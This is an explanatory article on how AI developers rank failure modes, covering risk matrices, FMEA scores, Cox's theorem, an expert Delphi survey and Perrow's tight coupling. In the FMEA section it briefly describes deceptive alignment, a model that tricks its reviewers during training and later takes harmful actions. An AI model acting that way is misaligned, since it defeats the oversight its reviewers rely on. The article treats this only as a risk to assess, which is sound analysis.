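# Ranking AI failures by how fast they escalate and whether they feed on themselves

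## What does it mean to rank AI failures, and what is the alternative to likelihood and severity?

Companies that build artificial intelligence (AI) systems rank the ways those systems can fail, and use the ranking to decide what to test, guard against and monitor first. Most rankings combine how likely each failure is with how much harm it would do. Some engineers and policy researchers propose supplementing or replacing these criteria with how fast a failure grows, how tightly the failing part connects to other systems, and whether the failure feeds on itself.

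Air Canada's chatbot gave a customer wrong information about bereavement fares, the discounts for people travelling because of a death in the family. *Reliability Engineering for AI Systems* (Pan, Hong and Xie, 2026) lists the resulting legal case among recent AI failures. As far as the case shows, the harm stopped with that customer. Now suppose that another airline runs several AI agents, programs that use a language model to take actions such as issuing refunds or answering e-mail, and that one of them saves the same wrong fare rule in a memory they all share. The first customer to get a wrong answer is no worse off than Air Canada's was. But the refund and e-mail agents also read the rule, so the error keeps reaching customers until someone finds and deletes the entry.

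An assessor who looks at how often such mistakes happen and how much harm one wrong answer does will rate the two failures alike. A more careful assessor would object that the severity of the shared-memory error includes the harm to all the later customers, so it was higher from the start. Much of the disagreement about ranking is about that objection.

### Why developers rank failures at all

Setting priorities is necessary because testing time, safeguards, staff and public attention are limited, according to *Frontier AI Safety and Governance 2026* (2026), a report from the World Internet Conference, an international organisation based in Beijing. Developers also have to prioritise their analysis. In *The Role of Risk Modeling in Advanced AI Risk Management*, Touzet, Papadatos and colleagues (2025) advise them to quantify first the scenarios that probably contribute most to the total risk.

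A high rank leads to more scrutiny. *Frontier AI Risk Assessment* (Simkin, Pope and colleagues, 2025), from the chip and software company NVIDIA, sorts models into five risk classes. A model in the top class needs a detailed assessment and approval from an independent committee. For a model in the bottom two classes, the engineering team documents the model's evaluation results.

NVIDIA's classes apply to whole models, but most of the methods below rank failure modes, the particular ways a system can go wrong. It isn't always obvious where one failure mode ends and another begins. *Controlling the Probability of Unknown Unknowns in Pre-Deployment Testing of AI Systems* (2026) offers a practical test for this. Two incidents belong to the same failure mode if the same specific mechanism would detect or prevent both, and advice like "be more careful" does not count as a mechanism. Ranking failure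 modes defined this way comes close to ranking fixes, which is what a developer needs.

Whether the two errors count as one failure mode still depends on which fix the assessor has in mind. Requiring agents to give a source for anything they save to shared memory would stop the shared-memory error but not the Air Canada chatbot's error. An automatic check of every answer against the published fares would catch both. An assessor thinking only of that check would record the two errors as one failure mode, and the ratings would not reflect the difference in how they spread.

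### Likelihood, severity and the risk matrix

Likelihood is the chance that a failure happens in a stated period, such as a year. Severity is how much harm the failure does if it happens. Safety engineers have long defined risk as some combination of the two, and Touzet and colleagues take that definition from an international standard for product safety and apply it to AI.

European regulation also uses probability and severity. The European Union's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice sets out how the makers of large models can meet their duties under the EU's AI Act. According to CSET, a policy research centre at Georgetown University, providers following the Code estimate both for every systemic risk they identify. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026) reproduces the Code's examples of acceptable formats. A provider may use a single word such as "moderate" or "critical",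 a pair such as "unlikely" and "high", or a range of percentages with a range of damage in euros.

A risk matrix is a table that turns a likelihood category and a severity category into one priority rating. The British government uses a large one in its National Risk Register to compare threats as different as pandemics and cyberattacks. A small one, with invented categories, might look like this:

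| | Minor harm | Serious harm | Severe harm |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Likely this year** | Medium | High | High |
| **Possible this year** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Unlikely this year** | Low | Low | Medium |

The assessor picks a row and a column and reads off the priority. A chatbot quoting a wrong fare is likely but minor, so it gets "medium". The wrong fare stored in shared memory also gets "medium" if the assessor considers only its effect on the first customer. An agent deleting the airline's booking records is unlikely but severe, so it gets "medium" too.

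The categories form an ordinal scale, which puts them in order without measuring how far apart they are. "Severe" is worse than "serious", but the scale doesn't show whether it is twice as bad or a thousand times as bad. Numbering the categories 1, 2 and 3 does not change that. Partly for this reason, a matrix can give the smaller of two risks the higher priority, as analysts have proved mathematically.

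### Failure mode and effects analysis

Many engineers use a longer procedure, failure mode and effects analysis (FMEA). The US military wrote down a version in 1949, and NASA, the aviation industry and car makers adopted it later.

The assessors go through a system part by part and record each failure mode's causes and its effects on the part itself, on the level above and on the whole system. In a textbook example, a rubber seal in an aircraft's brakes leaks, pressure in the main brake hose drops, the left wheel stops braking, and the aircraft slows poorly and drifts sideways on the runway.

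In the common scored version, the assessors then give each failure mode three ratings from 1 to 10: severity, occurrence (how often it happens) and detection (how hard it is to catch before it does harm, with 10 the hardest). They multiply the three ratings to get a risk priority number between 1 and 1,000. If the wrong fare answer rates 3 for severity, 7 for occurrence and 6 for detection, its number is 126. The assessors address the failure modes in order, starting with the highest number.

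FMEA can trace how a failure spreads, as the brake entry does in following one leak to a runway accident. But its usual ground rules treat each failure as the only one in the system, with every other part working normally. That assumption suits a leaking seal better than the airline's agents, several of which may already be acting on the wrong rule by the time anyone looks. None of the three ratings measures how fast a failure spreads, either.

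AI researchers have begun to adapt the method. Pan and colleagues list twelve failure modes of AI systems, including corrupted memory and loss of information between agents, and give the causes, warning signs and controls for each, but they do not score the failures. Touzet and colleagues rate one example in words, deceptive alignment, in which a model learns in training to trick the people who review its outputs and later takes harmful actions of its own. They call its severity catastrophic, its occurrence low but above zero and the chance of detecting it extremely low, and conclude that the resulting score is extreme. That conclusion is less secure on 1 to 10 scales, where ratings of 10, 2 and 10 multiply to 200, not far above the 126 for a wrong fare.

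### How failures spread

The alternative proposals depend on a few terms from the study of accidents, and people often run them together.

Tight coupling is a link between parts with so little slack or delay that trouble in one reaches the next before anyone can act. Williams and Yampolskiy (2021), in *Understanding and Avoiding AI Failures*, contrast an assembly line with automated stock trading. On the line, a few seconds pass between steps, so an operator who sees a problem can intervene. Automated trading can go from apparently normal to catastrophic before its operators realise anything is wrong. The sociologist Charles Perrow made tight coupling one of the two central concepts in his theory of accidents.

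A cascade is a chain in which each failure causes further failures. For example, a flight that arrives late delays the next departure, which then arrives late somewhere else. *Left shifting analysis of Human-Autonomous Team interactions to analyse risks of autonomy* (2025) takes as its worked example an AI tool that helps air traffic controllers adjust the runway schedule so that delays spread less. The paper also makes the general point that a design can amplify or dampen a failure as it spreads.

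A common cause is a single fault that makes many parts fail at once without the failures causing each other, as when a power cut stops every lift in a building. It can look just like a cascade from outside, but it needs a different remedy. Cutting the links between parts stops a cascade but doesn't help with a power cut; the building needs a second power supply for that.

AI systems are exposed to common causes of failure because so many of them run on the same few models. If two independent checkers each miss one error in ten, both will miss about one in a hundred. Two copies of the same model may miss the same errors, which would make the pair hardly better than one copy. Pan and colleagues cite experiments in which agents running the same model tended to fail together. *AI Alignment Strategies from a Risk Perspective* (2025) applies the same reasoning to safety techniques, since a developer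 who stacks several of them gets less protection than expected if they share a weakness. *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) has separate entries for cascading failures and for what it calls monoculture collapse.

In a reinforcing loop, a change causes effects that increase it further. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) gives the example of a communications network failure that hinders emergency coordination, which delays repairs and prolongs the failure. In a damping loop, the effects reduce the original change, as when a thermostat turns off the heating because a room is too warm. The same paper notes, however, that the effects of a reinforcing loop may stay bounded. An analyst has to establish the direction and strength of a loop for each system.

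The airline's shared-memory error, as described so far, is a cascade, because one bad entry leads to many bad answers. It becomes a reinforcing loop if the agents also save their answers to the shared memory. Other agents then find those wrong answers too, and the rule looks better supported as they accumulate.

### Three versions of the proposal

People who want speed and feedback to count in a ranking can mean quite different things by it.

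The most radical version would replace likelihood and severity. The World Internet Conference comes closest. It sorts risks by urgency, which covers how often harm already occurs, how fast it spreads and how much time is left to intervene, and by potential consequences, which cover reach, duration and reversibility. It sets no numerical thresholds. The result is a choice between four kinds of response:

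- rapid containment, where harm is urgent but local
- long-term monitoring, where it is widespread but builds slowly
- safeguards before release, where it is urgent, widespread and hard to undo
- routine management for the rest

This is useful because speed probably affects what kind of response a failure needs more than how much. But it only partly replaces likelihood and severity. How often harm occurs is closely related to likelihood, and reach and duration make up much of severity. Replacing both completely looks hard to defend, because a harmless catchphrase that spread quickly among chatbots would then outrank a rare fault that killed someone immediately.

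A milder version keeps likelihood and severity and adds speed or feedback as extra ratings. NVIDIA's method, by Simkin and colleagues, does this for speed. It multiplies ratings for likelihood, severity and observability. The severity rating is the sum of a duration score and a "speed of onset" score, which is 2 for instantaneous, 1 for rapid and 0.5 for gradual. An intermittent failure scores 1 for duration, so going from gradual to instantaneous onset raises its severity from 1.5 to 3 and doubles its overall score.

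However, how quickly a harm starts is different from how quickly it grows. A chatbot's wrong answer does its harm at once and goes no further. The shared-memory error builds up over days, so it would score as gradual and, other things equal, rank lower. Adding a rating for speed can therefore make the ranking worse if it measures onset instead of growth.

*Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026) rates the failures of agents on other factors: the scope of the harm, how reversible it is, how autonomous the agent is, and the chance of detecting the failure in time. The paper describes its ratings as illustrative and does not claim to have validated them.

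The most conservative version keeps likelihood and severity as the two headings and uses speed and feedback to estimate them better. Suppose a wrong fare costs each affected customer $400, and the error in shared memory reaches 250 customers before someone deletes it. The total harm is $100,000. In the matrix above, an assessor could reasonably move the failure from minor to serious, which would raise its priority from medium to high without adding a column.

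Feedback can change likelihood too. Touzet and colleagues describe an analyst who assumes that attempts at phishing, the use of fake messages to steal passwords, are independent and all have the same odds of success. But attackers learn from their failures, so the analyst underestimates the chance that one attempt will succeed. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* reports that some researchers now include amplification in their models of AI risk, including how harm accumulates and spreads through society.

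Severity by definition includes the harm a failure does as it spreads, which in principle favours the conservative version. But assessors may stop at the first effect they can see, and a separate rating would then at least make them consider the rest.

### What evidence each version needs

All of these versions are meant to improve on a crude table, so a proof that risk matrices misrank failures gives no reason to prefer one over another, and each version needs its own evidence.

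To justify replacing likelihood and severity, researchers would have to show that speed and feedback alone are better at identifying the most harmful failures. They could rank past incidents by each method, using only what people knew beforehand, and compare the rankings with the harm that followed.

An extra rating is useful only if it adds information that the existing ratings lack. If an assessor has already raised a failure's severity because it spreads, a speed rating counts the spread twice. Assessors would also have to roughly agree on each failure's rating, or the extra rating would mostly add noise.

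Better estimation has the most demanding data requirements. Someone has to measure how fast failures spread, how strong the feedback loops are and how long people take to respond, accurately enough that the resulting estimates beat an expert's direct guess. AI incident records are a poor starting point because, as Pan and colleagues observe, they rarely include exposure (how many tasks, hours or tool calls the systems had completed), so a count of incidents does not give a rate.

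## Where do likelihood-and-severity tables put risks in the wrong order?

A risk matrix can rank two hazards backwards even when the assessor knows the likelihood and severity of both exactly. Suppose that both quantities run from 0 to 1, that a 5 by 5 table divides each into equal bands of 0.2, and that the assessor multiplies the two band numbers to get a score:

| | Likelihood | Severity | Bands | Score | Likelihood × severity |
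|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Hazard A** | 0.21 | 0.41 | 2 and 3 | 6 | 0.086 |
| **Hazard B** | 0.19 | 0.99 | 1 and 5 | 5 | 0.188 |

Hazard A gets the higher score, although hazard B has more than twice the risk. Risk here means likelihood times severity, which is the average harm to expect. Both of A's values sit just above the bottom of their bands, and both of B's sit just below the top of theirs, so the table understates B's risk relative to A's on both likelihood and severity. The error is even larger for someone who gives extra weight to severe harm, because B is the more severe hazard. Better data would not fix the ranking, because the data were already perfect.

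### Cox's conditions for a consistent matrix

Louis Anthony Cox (2008), in *What's Wrong with Risk Matrices?*, examined the mathematics of these tables and asked what a well-designed one could still do. A step-by-step account of the argument appears in Eight to Late's *Cox's risk matrix theorem and its implications for project risk management*, a blog post from 2009. Cox sets three conditions:

- **Weak consistency.** Every risk with the top rating is larger than every risk with the bottom rating. The condition leaves the middle ratings alone.
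- **Betweenness.** A small rise in likelihood and severity never takes a risk from the bottom rating straight to the top one.
- **Consistent colouring.** Equal risks get equal ratings. No table can manage this everywhere, so Cox asks for it only at the top and bottom ratings, as far as the grid allows.

A likelihood of 0.2 with a severity of 0.5 gives a risk of 0.1, and so does a likelihood of 0.5 with a severity of 0.2. All hazards with a risk of 0.1 lie on a curve that slopes down across the table. Because the table's cells are rectangular, the curve cuts through some of them, and each cell it cuts contains risks both above and below 0.1.

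Weak consistency rules out most layouts. If a high cell and a low cell share an edge, the curve of equal risk through the middle of that edge runs through both cells. Some hazards in the low cell then lie above the curve and some in the high cell lie below it, so some hazards rated low carry more risk than some rated high, which violates weak consistency. A curve for a very small risk also passes through every cell in the bottom row and the left column, so none of those cells can be high.

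Cox's theorem follows from the three conditions together. Every cell in the bottom row and the left column has to be low, and no cell in the next row or column can be high. For a 3 by 3 table with three ratings, that leaves a single layout:

| | Lowest severity | Middle severity | Highest severity |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Highest likelihood** | Low | Medium | High |
| **Middle likelihood** | Low | Medium | Medium |
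| **Lowest likelihood** | Low | Low | Low |

A 4 by 4 table also has only one such arrangement of ratings. The bottom row and left column are rated low, the four cells in the top right corner are rated high, and the rest are rated medium.

The small matrix used above to rate the airline's failures breaks the betweenness condition. If its bands are equal thirds, a hazard with likelihood 0.33 and severity 0.66 rates low, while one with likelihood 0.34 and severity 0.67 rates high, even though the risk rises only from 0.218 to 0.228.

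Even the permitted layout puts some pairs of hazards in the wrong order. A hazard with likelihood 0.30 and severity 0.99 has a risk of 0.297 and rates low, while one with 0.34 for both has a risk of 0.116 and rates medium. The conditions only guarantee that a hazard rated high has a greater risk than one rated low. They also force every hazard in the lowest likelihood band to rate low, however severe it is. This is a problem for AI developers because failures like deceptive alignment, which Touzet and colleagues called catastrophic but unlikely, would fall in that band.

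### How many pairs a matrix can put in order

According to Cox, a typical matrix can correctly and unambiguously compare fewer than 10% of randomly chosen pairs of hazards. The permitted 3 by 3 table shows why the share is so small. Five of its nine cells are low, three are medium and one is high. If hazards fall evenly across the table, the chance that a random pair contains one low and one high hazard is 2 × 5/9 × 1/9, or about 12%. Another 43% of pairs share a rating, so the table does not order them. In the remaining 44%, the ratings differ by one step, and the order is usually right but never certain.

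Likelihood-and-severity tables can put risks in the wrong order when they give very different risks the same rating, a problem Cox calls range compression. *Problems with Risk Matrices Using Ordinal Scales* (Krisper, 2021) retells one of Cox's examples, which uses a US military safety standard. One machine leaks an ounce of fuel five times an hour, and another leaks ten pounds once a week. Both leaks arguably belong in the highest frequency category, which has no upper limit. The ten-pound leak ranks higher because it gets a worse severity rating, even though the small leak adds up to 52.5 pounds a week.

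In this example the table underrates the frequent, minor hazard, but in the opening example it underrated the rare, severe one, so an assessor can't correct the ranking by always moving the same kind of hazard up.

### When a matrix does worse than chance

Cox's most damaging result concerns hazards whose likelihood falls as their severity rises. *Can Public Health Risk Assessment Using Risk Matrices Be Misleading?* (Vatanpour, Hrudey and Dinu, 2015) explains it with a 2 by 2 table. The table rates a hazard low if it is low on both scales, high if it is high on both, and medium otherwise. Each hazard's likelihood equals the same fixed number minus its severity.

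Suppose each hazard's likelihood and severity add up to 0.75, and the table splits both scales at 0.5. A hazard with severity 0.40 and likelihood 0.35 is rated low, and its risk (likelihood times severity) is 0.14. A hazard with severity 0.65 and likelihood 0.10 is rated medium, but its risk is only 0.065. The same thing happens with every such pair, because all the low-rated hazards have risks between 0.125 and 0.141 and all the medium-rated ones have risks below 0.125. So whenever the table rates two of these hazards differently, it ranks them in the wrong order, while random guessing would get half of those pairs right.

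This pattern may be common. Vatanpour and colleagues point out that risk management tends to produce it, because people work hardest to make severe hazards rare. AI failures probably follow roughly the same pattern. Chatbots give wrong answers every day, while agents seldom delete a company's records.

But real hazards do not fall exactly on a line, so Vatanpour and colleagues used data on twelve infections that a blood transfusion can pass on. For most of the infections, Canadian figures from 1987 to 1996 showed how often they occurred in donated blood. The correlation between likelihood and severity was −0.81, where −1 would be a perfect inverse ordering. They then placed the infections in a matrix and compared the ratings with the calculated risks.

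The matrix did better than the theory might suggest, since every infection it rated medium had a larger calculated risk than every infection it rated low. Range compression was still severe, because the largest risk in the low category was 1,000 times the smallest. The researchers could produce a reversal only by inventing four more hazards from a curve fitted to the data. Two of these were rated medium with risks of 0.21 and 0.50, while a real virus with an estimated risk of 10 was rated low.

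The researchers concluded that Cox's concern was valid but limited in practice, and that matrices should inform decisions but not determine them. That seems fair for these infections, but it offers little reassurance for other fields, because the study covered only twelve hazards and the researchers assigned the severity values themselves, from 10 for the mildest infections to 100,000 for HIV. Their table also used logarithmic scales, which most office matrices with bands such as "minor" and "serious" do not specify.

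### What oil companies did with their matrices

*Inherent Flaws in Risk Matrices May Preclude Them From Being Best Practices* (2014), an article in the oil engineers' magazine JPT, summarizes a study by Philip Thomas, Reidar Bratvold and Eric Bickel of how engineers use these tables. They searched an industry database and found 527 papers that mentioned risk matrices. They kept the papers from 2000 onward that recommended matrices as best practice and showed one in use, then removed repeats of the same example, which left 30 papers.

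Most of the thirty coloured their tables inconsistently, for example by marking some cells red that were less risky than yellow ones. Range compression was also easy to find. One scale in the summary labels any loss above $20 million "catastrophic". A loss only slightly above that would get the same score as BP's losses from the 2010 Macondo blowout, which were on the scale of $50 billion, about 2,500 times as large.

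The review also found that the direction of the numbering can change the ranking, a fault that earlier critics had missed. Twenty-five of the papers gave worse outcomes higher numbers, and five gave them lower numbers. If the bands in the opening example are numbered from 5 down to 1, so that the lowest score is the worst, hazard A scores 4 × 3 = 12 and hazard B scores 5 × 1 = 5, and B correctly comes first. But the reversed numbering is no better in general. It would put a hazard with likelihood 0.01 and severity 0.81 ahead of one with 0.59 for both, although the second risk is more than 40 times as large.

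The three researchers also found that, under some scoring schemes, slightly moving the boundaries between categories could reorder the risks substantially. They could not measure how much the thirty published tables distorted the distances between risks, because none of the papers gave enough numbers.

All of this concerns published advice, so it doesn't establish that any company drilled a worse well because of its matrix. But the researchers also found no published study showing that matrices improve risk decisions, and Cox had complained six years earlier that hardly anyone had checked.

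### The risk priority number

The risk priority number in FMEA has only 120 possible values, although it looks far more precise than "low", "medium" and "high". It is the product of three ratings, which have 1,000 possible combinations. No combination gives a product between 900 and 1,000, for instance, while 24 different combinations give a product of 120.

Two failures can have the same product of ratings even when they clearly call for different treatment. The wrong fare answer got 126 from ratings of 3, 7 and 6. An agent that deletes the airline's booking records would also get 126 if its ratings were 9, 2 and 7.

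Errors in the ratings also have unequal effects. If the assessors raise the severity of the wrong fare by one point, its number goes up by 42, while the same change for the deleted records adds only 14. A small misjudgement about a mild but frequent failure can therefore move it above several severe ones.

These oddities arise because multiplication isn't defined for ordinal ratings. Krisper adds that the usual severity scale puts different kinds of harm on a single list, from annoyances through lost functions to safety failures. The detection rating is also a problem, because an easily detected failure gets a much lower number even though it does the same harm when it happens. The publisher Wolters Kluwer finds a similar multiplication in safety guidance from Britain's Civil Aviation Authority, where a "remote" and "hazardous" event gets twice the score of an "improbable" and "major" one,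 as if it were twice as risky.

The car industry, one of the heaviest users of FMEA, dropped the risk priority number in 2019. In a joint handbook, the American and German industry associations AIAG and VDA objected that the number gives equal weight to all three ratings, so very different combinations end up with similar scores. They replaced it with an "action priority" of high, medium or low, which assessors look up in a table. The table puts severity first, then occurrence, then detection.

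This deals with the deleted-records example, since a severity of 9 now counts for more than a severity of 3. It also avoids multiplying ordinal ratings. But it sorts 1,000 combinations into only three groups, so range compression remains, and assessors have to decide the order within each group.

### Better scales and better labels

Defenders of matrices can reply that many of these faults come from bad design. The most useful repair is a logarithmic scale, with each band a fixed multiple of the one below, such as 0.1% to 1%, then 1% to 10%. If both axes use tenfold bands, the assessor can add the two band numbers, because adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying likelihood by severity. Two hazards with the same total may still differ by nearly a hundredfold, but if their totals differ by two or more, their order is always right.

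The assessor loses that guarantee by multiplying the bands instead of adding them. On such a scale, bands 1 and 5 represent roughly the same risk as bands 3 and 3. Both pairs add up to 6, but their products are 5 and 9. The assessor also has to know the order of magnitude of each likelihood and severity, which many risk workshops can't estimate for a new kind of AI failure.

In *Recommendations on the use and design of risk matrices* (2015), the Danish safety researcher Nijs Jan Duijm went further and proposed a diagram with continuous scales instead of cells. The assessor marks each hazard at its estimated likelihood and severity. Hazards A and B would appear at their estimated values, and the assessor could draw a wide smudge instead of a dot for an uncertain estimate.

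How people read the finished table is a separate matter. Sutherland, Recchia and colleagues (2021), in *How People Understand Risk Matrices*, ran two randomised experiments with members of the British public. They based their tables on the National Risk Register, where each likelihood band is five times the previous one. In the first experiment, 1,426 people saw information about made-up flood risks in one of four forms and answered 18 questions comparing them. The average scores were:

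| Form | Average score out of 18 |
|---|---|
| Standard matrix | 7.60 |
| Matrix with square cells | 7.20 |
| Matrix whose cells grow towards the top right | 7.75 |
| Short paragraph of text | 7.21 |

Only the group using the matrix with growing cells scored higher than the text group by more than chance would explain, and the difference was small. People in every group answered fewer than half the questions correctly.

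The second experiment, with 1,273 new participants, changed the labels. Some people saw bands numbered 1 to 5, and others saw 1, 5, 25, 125 and 625, which show the fivefold steps directly. The average score was 7.61 with the ordinary numbers and 10.39 with the larger ones. Part of that gain came from questions asking how many times more likely one risk was than another, which people could answer directly from the new labels. But the gain was still large when Sutherland and colleagues left those questions out.

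The experiments tested how well members of the general public read the tables. They didn't test professional assessors or how people rate hazards, and a clear label can't correct a rating that puts a hazard in the wrong band. Still, the result suggests that the familiar numbers 1 to 5 actively mislead people about size, and relabelling an axis takes almost no effort.

### Can a survey of experts separate the risks of AI?

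The largest recent attempt to rank AI risks avoids several of these problems. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 272 experts about 24 kinds of risk, from discrimination to AI-enabled weapons. It used the Delphi method, in which participants answer in several rounds, see the group's anonymous answers and reasons, and can revise their own. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025.

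The experts did not pick a cell in a table. For each risk, they divided 100 points among five levels of harm over the next five years: negligible, minor, substantial, severe and catastrophic. "Catastrophic" meant, for example, more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in losses, or the worldwide collapse of democracy. In a "business as usual" scenario without new safeguards, 18 of the 24 risks got at least a 10% chance of catastrophic harm. These five had the highest average severity on a scale from 1 to 5:

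| Risk | Average severity | Chance of catastrophic harm | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities, such as deception or weapons design | 3.49 | 21.5% | 16.9–26.4% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 3.49 | 21.0% | 15.1–27.5% |
| Competitive dynamics (an AI race) | 3.49 | 16.6% | 12.0–21.6% |
| Centralisation of power | 3.47 | 18.0% | 12.1–24.8% |
| False information | 3.44 | 12.8% | 8.9–18.1% |

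The average severities are nearly useless for ranking these five risks, because the gap between first and fifth is only 0.05 points. Averaging also brings back the ordinal problem that the 100 points avoided. Under the survey's definitions, a substantial financial loss is at most $100 million and a catastrophic one is at least $100 billion. A risk certain to do substantial harm would average 3. So would a risk with an even chance of negligible or catastrophic harm, though its expected loss would be at least $50 billion.

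The chances of catastrophic harm are more informative. Dangerous capabilities got 21.5% and false information 12.8%. The two intervals overlap slightly, but a rough calculation from them suggests that chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in a hundred. The gap between dangerous capabilities and competitive dynamics is less convincing, since chance would produce it about one time in six. The estimates for dangerous capabilities and weapons are indistinguishable.

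Those calculations account only for chance in who answered. Experts rated just the risks in their own areas, so a different group of 34 to 163 people rated each risk. If specialists in cyberweapons worry more than specialists in misinformation, the ranking partly reflects that difference. Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that people may be especially concerned about their own field, and that AI risk specialists may be less well calibrated than experienced forecasters.

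The headline figure of 18 out of 24 separates the risks even less. It sorts them into groups of 18 and 6, which leaves 168 of the 276 possible pairs unranked. Saeri and colleagues describe 10% as a reference level, not an objective threshold, and warn that small changes to the definitions of harm could move individual risks across it. The figure is better evidence that the experts were worried about most of the risks than of which risk should come first.

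The order also depends on what the experts were asked. When they assumed practical, cost-effective safeguards, their estimated chance of catastrophe from competitive dynamics fell to 7%, while the estimate for environmental harm stayed at 12%. When all the experts chose the three risks that worried them most, overreliance on AI came eighth, although it ranked twentieth by severity. None of these orderings is obviously wrong. A developer choosing where to spend money might reasonably care most about the risks that safeguards can reduce, but the survey did not set out to measure this.

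### Time and interaction

Most of the problems so far come from sorting quantities into ordered categories and then treating the category numbers as measurements. The survey has a different problem, which finer scales would not fix, because its question covers five years as a whole. A disaster that unfolds in an afternoon and one that builds over four years count the same if they cause the same harm, even though people would have far more time to stop the second.

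The survey also has separate questions for each risk, although some risks cause others. Under its definition of competitive dynamics, a race makes developers more likely to release unsafe systems. Slowing the race would presumably reduce several other risks on the list, but no single row shows that benefit.

The chance of at least one catastrophe depends heavily on how the risks are connected, and Saeri and colleagues deliberately did not estimate it. If the 18 risks were independent and each had a 10% chance, the overall chance would be about 85%. If every catastrophe on the list came from the same underlying events, it could be as low as 21.5%, the chance of the most likely single risk. The researchers expect the outcomes to be correlated, but we can't tell how strongly from the individual ratings.

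The experts probably accounted for some feedback effects in their scores. MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, the research team's summary, quotes one participant as saying that the centralisation of power creates "self-reinforcing dynamics that are difficult to reverse". That expert may well have given more points to catastrophe for this reason, so adding a separate feedback score would risk counting the same effect twice.

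A rating for speed or feedback could fill these gaps, but it would not fix the ordinal faults. If hazards A and B from the opening example both get a speed score of 3, multiplying it in gives A 18 and B 15, so A still wrongly ranks first. If B were faster, the new score might put it first, but only by accident.

Adding a fourth rating to a risk priority number makes ties more common. Four ratings from 1 to 10 can be combined in 10,000 ways but give only 275 different products, so about 36 combinations share each product on average, compared with about 8 for three ratings. The same objection to multiplying ratings applies to NVIDIA's formula, which multiplies in a score for speed of onset.

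The airline's shared-memory error is the opposite case. An assessor who looked only at the first customer could have measured that customer's loss exactly and still missed the other 249. The assessor would have counted them by also asking how far the error could spread.

*Warnings based on risk matrices* (Taggart and Wilke, 2025) proposes a framework for weather hazard warnings that takes some account of time by using separate matrices for long, middle and short lead times (Taggart, 2025). But lead time is the interval before a hazard arrives, and it does not indicate how fast the damage will grow afterwards.

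A developer who wants to add speed to a ranking could record it in hours, for example as the time a failure takes to double in size, rather than create another ordinal scale. Measuring this is harder than choosing a number from 1 to 5.

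## Can tight coupling be measured?

Engineers can measure parts of tight coupling, such as the time between a component's failure and its first effect on the next component. An overall coupling score is much harder to defend, because accident researchers define coupling differently and disagree about which systems are tightly coupled.

### Perrow's two properties

Charles Perrow set out his theory in the book *Normal Accidents* (1984). Perrow, in *Accidents, Normal*, a later encyclopedia entry, lists the signs of tight and loose coupling:

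| Tight coupling | Loose coupling |
|---|---|
| The process cannot wait | Delays are possible |
| Steps have a fixed order | The order can change |
| Only one method reaches the goal | Other methods exist |
| Supplies, equipment and staff have little slack | There is slack to draw on |
| Backups exist only where designers put them | People can find backups on the spot |
| Substitutes are few and planned in advance | Substitutes turn up by chance |

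Perrow's second property is interactive complexity, meaning that parts affect each other in ways operators neither expect nor see. Its signs include closely packed equipment, a part that serves several others, feedback loops, and instruments that show conditions only indirectly. A chemical plant that uses waste heat from one stage to warm another is complex. An assembly line is "linear" because a failure in the middle won't interact unexpectedly with one near the end.

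Perrow placed systems on a chart with coupling on one axis and complexity on the other. These are some of the examples:

| | Linear | Complex |
|---|---|---|
| **Tight coupling** | Dams, rail transport | Nuclear plants, chemical plants, space missions |
| **Loose coupling** | Assembly lines, most manufacturing | Universities, military expeditions |

When part of a dam fails, engineers can understand what is happening but can't isolate the damage. A university is harder to understand, but it can replace an absent teacher or reverse a bad decision.

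Perrow argued that systems with both properties will eventually have accidents in which two or more failures, perhaps small ones, combine unexpectedly. The operators misread the situation, and the trouble spreads before they work out what is wrong. He called these "system accidents", or "normal accidents" because they are inherent in the system, though they may be very rare. He concluded that society should abandon, shrink or redesign such systems if one accident could kill hundreds of people.

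### Three Mile Island

The theory grew out of the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant in Pennsylvania in March 1979. A relief valve stuck open and let cooling water escape. Emergency pumps started replacing the water, but pressure rose in a tank called the pressuriser while falling in the reactor core. The operators had learned to avoid overfilling the pressuriser, so they cut back the emergency water. More than half of the core melted.

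The system was so complex that a correct reading from one part misled the operators about another. Tight coupling left them little time, since a core without enough water can suffer damage within minutes. Perrow counts four failures in the accident and says the operators could easily have handled any one of them alone.

*Normal Accident at Three Mile Island* (Perrow, 1981) also describes a very similar event 18 months earlier at the Davis-Besse plant in Ohio. A relief valve failed there too, and the operators made the same mistake with the emergency water. But the reactor was running at about 9% of capacity, and they found the faulty valve before the core was damaged. The low power probably gave them more time. If so, a single coupling score for a reactor design would leave out the reactor's power level, which was one of the things that mattered most.

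An engineer at the reactor's manufacturer wrote a memo about the Davis-Besse mistake, but the company sent the warning to other plants only after Three Mile Island. Perrow blamed this partly on loose coupling between the plants and the rest of the industry, which protected each plant from trouble elsewhere but also hindered warnings. Similarly, if the airline in the earlier example gave each AI agent a separate memory, both a wrong fare rule and its correction would spread less.

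### Would two assessors give the same score?

The direct test would be to have several people separately score how tightly coupled the same systems are, then compare their scores. The evidence so far is less direct, and most of it is discouraging.

One problem is that the definitions keep shifting. In the 1981 article, Perrow used "highly interactive" and "tightly coupled" to mean the same thing, but the 1984 theory treats complexity and tight coupling as separate properties. It still lists a shortage of substitutes as a sign of both, so a plant without spare parts would rate higher on each. Perrow counts feedback loops as a sign of complexity, whereas Williams and Yampolskiy associate them with tight coupling. If the airline's agents reread their own saved answers, an assessor could count that loop as either. In *The limits of normal accident theory* (1999), the Australian sociologist Andrew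 Hopkins called the concepts ill-defined and said this left serious doubt about what the theory covers.

Experts also disagree about real systems. Some researchers have cited American air traffic control as a complex, tightly coupled system that has very few accidents. Dulac, Marais and Leveson (2011), in *Beyond Normal Accidents and High Reliability Organizations*, reply that it is safe because its designers deliberately loosened the coupling. They divided the airspace into sectors, limited the handovers between them, and kept aircraft far enough apart for controllers to correct mistakes. Perrow, in his encyclopedia entry, lists the air transport system, including traffic control, as complex and tightly coupled, but adds that separation rules loosened it somewhat. These experts disagree about whether the distance between aircraft counts as slack, but they could agree on the distance itself,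 so an assessor would do better to record that.

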